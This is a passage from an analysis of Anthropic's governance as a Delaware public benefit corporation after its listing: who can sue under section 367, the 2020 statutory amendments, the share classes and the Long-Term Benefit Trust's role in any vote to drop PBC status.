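Claude's users, members of the public, and workers whose jobs Claude has replaced cannot enforce the balancing requirement, however badly a decision by Anthropic's board affects them, because being affected by the company does not make them stockholders. A person who invests through an index fund is in a similar position because the fund owns the shares.

Anthropic's employees can sue only if they own enough stock, alone or together. The company planned to issue its staff Class E stock, which carries a vote on limited matters. According to Anthropic, this stock has no economic rights, so employees would probably have to rely on their ordinary shares to reach a $2 million holding.

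The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably cannot meet the threshold alone either, though this is an inference from the statute and the structure of the trust's stock. Ortutay reported that the trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic rights and which it cannot sell. The share therefore has no obvious market value. It is also far less than 2% of the company's stock, since the shares from the IPO and the accompanying private sale come to about 1.44 billion, and 2% of those alone would be nearly 29 million.

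The trustees might still be able to sue alongside stockholders who together owned $2 million of stock, because section 367 lets plaintiffs meet the threshold collectively. The trust's agreement with Anthropic might give it further rights, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the agreement was not public. It is odd that the body Anthropic created to protect its mission would need investors' help to enforce that mission in court.

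By contrast, the companies that bought $26.0 billion of Class N stock in the private sale should easily meet section 367's ownership requirement, because the section does not require voting stock. Class N stock is not listed, but a court could readily assign it a market value because it has the same economic rights as the listed Class A stock and generally converts into it on a sale to an unaffiliated buyer. Two of the buyers, Google and Microsoft, sell their own AI products. They may therefore be able to sue over how Anthropic's board weighs the interests of humanity, while a person harmed by Claude cannot bring such a suit.

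### Suits over a missing statement

Section 367 sets an ownership threshold for suits to enforce section 365(a), but it does not mention section 366. If Anthropic failed to deliver a benefit statement, a stockholder with only a few shares could argue that the threshold did not apply and ask the court to order the company to produce the statement. The text supports that argument, although section 366 provides no remedy and does not make any public agency responsible for checking compliance.

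The argument would be weaker if the company had delivered a poor statement. A stockholder could reasonably complain that the statement left out one of the four required parts. But if she complained that the objectives were too modest or the assessment too generous, she would be challenging the board's judgment about the public benefit, and a court might decide that she was really trying to enforce section 365(a) without owning enough stock.

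### Whether stockholders would defend the mission

Critics of the PBC form object that it relies on the wrong people to enforce it. Everyone who meets the ownership threshold for suing at Anthropic has a large financial interest in the company and usually gains when its profits rise. Most stockholders would have little reason to complain if the board released a profitable model too early. They would have more reason to sue over a costly delay, and section 365(a) gives them a basis for doing so because it requires the board to include their pecuniary interests in its balancing. A hedge fund that wants faster releases can use the $2 million test as easily as a stockholder who wants more testing.

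Stockholders do not all want the same thing, and the listing has made it practical for those who care about safety to meet the threshold together. Before the listing, a hundred stockholders would have needed an average of $193 million in stock each. At the offering price, they would have needed about $20,000 each, or 241 shares. At $114.44 a share, each would need only 175 shares. Some might be early employees, while others might buy stock specifically to gain a say in how the company behaves.

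Such a group would also have to pay for the case. Lawyers often bring stockholder suits in return for a share of the money recovered, but a suit to make a company more cautious might recover nothing. Courts can order a company to pay the lawyers if a suit produces another substantial benefit for the company or its stockholders, but the lawyers would have to win first, and the director safe harbor makes that unlikely. A group with $2 million of stock might have more influence by requesting board records and asking public questions about the benefit statement. Gadinis told Ortutay that he expected the listing to bring out much more information, partly because companies answer such questions to build trust with investors.

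## The 2020 amendments and the vote to give up the legal form

Anthropic's directors must balance the three interests only while the company remains a PBC. Delaware once required a special stockholder vote for a company to give up that status. The legislature removed the requirement in July 2020, in an act (82 Del. Laws, c. 256) that also made it harder to sue PBC directors.

### What the 2020 act changed

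The act rewrote parts of sections 363, 365 and 367. According to the notes in the Delaware Code, sections 365 and 367 had not changed since 2013, while section 363 had already changed once, in 2015.

| Provision | Rule before the 2020 act | Present rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363: becoming a PBC | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock had to approve | No special vote | The ordinary vote for a charter amendment or merger applies |
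| Section 363: ceasing to be a PBC | Two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock had to approve | No special vote | A simple majority is enough unless the charter demands more |
| Section 363: appraisal | Many stockholders who had not voted for becoming a PBC could have a court set a fair price for their shares | No special right | Objectors have only the appraisal rights that apply to mergers generally |
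| Section 365(c): directors' stock | No rule | Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict | Directors who own stock can still use the safe harbor |
| Section 365(c): exculpation | A charter could say that a disinterested failure to balance was neither disloyal nor in bad faith | The same protection applies unless the charter says otherwise | Directors get the protection automatically |
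| Section 367: suits | Stockholders with large enough holdings could bring a derivative suit | Nobody may bring any type of suit without a large enough holding | Direct suits must meet the threshold too |

The last change extended the ownership threshold to direct suits. The 2013 text said only that stockholders who met the threshold "may maintain a derivative lawsuit", so a smaller stockholder could have argued that a direct suit needed no minimum holding. The $2 million alternative for listed companies dates from 2013, and the legislature has never raised it.

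### How the vote fell from 90% to a simple majority

The 2013 act made it harder for a corporation to become a PBC than to stop being one. An existing corporation could become a PBC only if holders of 90% of the shares in every class agreed, including classes that normally had no vote. Giving up the form required a two-thirds vote of every class. A PBC needed the same vote to rewrite its public benefit, to drop an optional promise about its benefit statement and, in most cases, to merge into an ordinary corporation. Stockholders who objected to giving up the form never had an appraisal right under section 363, which covered only the change to a PBC.

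In 2015 the legislature set the votes to adopt and to give up the public benefit form at two-thirds of the outstanding stock entitled to vote. Holders of non-voting stock lost their vote on these changes, and most holders of listed stock lost the appraisal right. The 2020 act removed the two-thirds requirement and what remained of the appraisal right.

Supporters of the 2020 act wanted more existing companies, especially listed ones, to adopt the form. Unvoted shares count against a charter amendment, so if 70% of the shares were voted, a company needed about 95% of those to reach two-thirds of the total, whereas a simple majority requires about 71%. A company also could not predict how much it would owe under the appraisal right, because a court would set the price.

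The 2020 act lowered the votes needed to adopt and to give up the PBC form. The two votes had been equal since 2015, so the common criticism that the act made leaving as easy as joining is mistaken. A stronger criticism is that the form is now less durable, because a bare majority can give it up even when other investors and employees chose the company for its mission. Supporters can answer that a bare majority can also approve a merger that ends the company, and that any PBC may require a larger vote in its charter.

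### What Anthropic's charter requires

Anthropic has never been subject to the special vote, because it was founded as a PBC in 2021, after the amendments.

Section 242 of the DGCL sets the default rule for charter amendments. The board adopts a resolution proposing the amendment and declaring it advisable, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. A class of stock also votes separately if the amendment would harm its special rights. If a charter requires a larger vote for some change, the company can remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. Anthropic could therefore have restored the old two-thirds rule in its own charter, or adopted a stricter one.

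Whether it did so is unclear. The cover page of Anthropic's registration statement describes the share classes but does not give the vote needed to amend the charter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), an academic study of the charter in force in early 2026, says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had no veto over major decisions. It says the trust had only a right to five days' notice of certain transactions, and that this right did not cover a change in the public benefit. But a table in the same paper lists a trust veto over changes to the public benefit.

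Some voting thresholds still in circulation come from a private-company charter that Anthropic has since replaced. AI Lab Watch analyzed that charter in 2024 and quoted thresholds of 75% of most preferred stock or, as an alternative, 85% of the general voting power. Those thresholds seem to have governed the conversion of the trust's stock into ordinary stock, which also needed the trust's consent. They did not set the vote for dropping PBC status.

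### Who holds the votes after the listing

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders. Anthropic now has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
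| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | One share, held by the co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new stock cannot dilute the Class F share. The co-founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, would keep the share even if they gave away 98%. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share ends once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days.

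The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, which gives the founders control of those three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects the other four, but one of them requires an additional approval, and it is unclear who must give it. Without that fourth director, the trust would have no majority. In early October, before the listing, loops reported that one of the trust's seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, a board with an empty trust seat could split three to three and leave the decision to him.

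The trustees choose their successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them indefinitely. Four of the five positions were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

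### A proposal to drop PBC status

Suppose a rival is growing faster and investors want Anthropic to become an ordinary corporation. Only the board can put a charter amendment to a vote, so the investors would have to persuade the directors to propose one. The amendment would delete the public benefit from Article III and the PBC statement from the heading, and replace "PBC" in the company's name.

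If all seven directors vote, four must agree, so the three whom the founders control would need at least one of the trust's four. The trustees cannot tell a director how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, but they can generally remove a director they elected and choose another. If the trustees were united and all the trust's seats were filled, they could therefore stop the proposal at this stage. The directors would still owe the duty to balance when they voted on whether to end that duty, though the safe harbor could protect them whichever way they voted.

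The amendment would then go to the stockholders. Under the default rule, the Class F share would have enough votes to pass or block it alone. Four of the seven co-founders could probably decide the result, however the public stockholders voted.

If the founders deadlocked, Class A would decide, and the outcome could depend on whether the Class F share copies only the votes cast or also the abstentions. Lichtenberg's description fits either method. If 70% of the Class A stock voted, with 60% of those votes in favor, the yes votes would come to about 21% of the total voting power. If the Class F share copied the 60–40 split, it would add about 30 points and the amendment would pass with 51%. If it also copied the abstentions, only 42% of the total would be in favor and the amendment would fail.

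Amazon and Google would probably have no vote with their Class N stock on whether Anthropic drops its PBC status. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court held that non-voting stockholders had no right to a separate vote on an amendment that protected officers from some lawsuits. The amendment affected every class's ability to sue, so it did not take away a right special to the non-voting class. PBC status also applies to all of Anthropic's stockholders alike, so by the same reasoning the trust would have no class vote on dropping it. The trust would have a class vote on an amendment that took away its power to elect directors.

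The same shares would have produced different results under the earlier statutes. Under the 2013 rule, the trust could have vetoed the change by itself, because every class voted and the trust's single share is an entire class. Under the 2015 rule, the founders would have needed about a third of the Class A votes in addition to their Class F share. Their own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each, would have supplied some of those votes.

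If the amendment passed, the trust could still elect four directors, but they would owe only the duties of an ordinary board. The trust would therefore lose much of the legal freedom that made those seats useful.

### Overriding the trust

The trustees' power to block also depends on nobody removing them first. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would grow over time. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Anthropic has not published the required percentage. Loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the override mechanism must be in the private trust agreement.

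The listing may have changed who can use the vote to give up PBC status. Mowshowitz's summary of the registration statement says that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would probably do this through the employees' Class E stock, though this is an inference. If overruling the trust instead depends on the general vote, outside investors could never reach a supermajority without the founders, because Class A has only 49.9% of the vote. Either way, founders who wanted to drop PBC status could try to replace the trust's directors before proposing the amendment.

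Critics think such an override defeats the purpose of having a trust. A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, adds that stockholders are also among the few who can enforce the trust's terms in court. They might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who allow "unsafe but profitable strategies".

The chapter's larger argument is that weakening ordinary stockholders does not remove the pressure for profit. That pressure also comes from "superstakeholders", such as scarce engineers and large technology companies, who hold a share of the business's future profits and on whom it depends. Anthropic's present structure partly fits this account. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, and although their Class N stock has no general vote, suppliers have contracts that govern financing and payment. Zinner cautions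 that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. If Class E does help override the trust, employees paid partly in stock would have formal power over the body meant to resist the profit motive.

Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes the trustees more likely to do too little for the mission, but they worry that people whom nobody can remove may do too much for it. They define "guardians" as people who appoint one another and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They find only three companies with both guardians and a sharp conflict between mission and profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

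Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, in 2000 and let a self-perpetuating board protect its social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, so the board had hurt investors and also brought about the result it was trying to prevent.

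Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023. He returned within days, nearly all the directors who had opposed him left, and safety-minded researchers later founded possible competitors.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, as the paper partly concedes. OpenAI's board also gave way because employees threatened to move to Microsoft, so the episode supports the Harvard chapter's point about employees at least as well as it supports giving investors a kill switch. Fried and Reiter do not know why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis, though they are confident its kill switch lowers the risk. They expect investors to use it only against trustees who seem unreasonable, because removing them when humanity was really in danger could provoke public anger or government action. But they wrote in May 2026, before the founders received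 the Class F share.

Fried told Fortune (2026) that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under successors "who are not as congenial" as the people in charge now. At Anthropic, the founders' control is designed to end, while the trust's share has no expiration date. Once too few founders remain, Class A holders will decide the general vote. They could then approve or reject a proposal to drop PBC status, but under the default rule the board, whose majority the trust elects, would have to propose it first.
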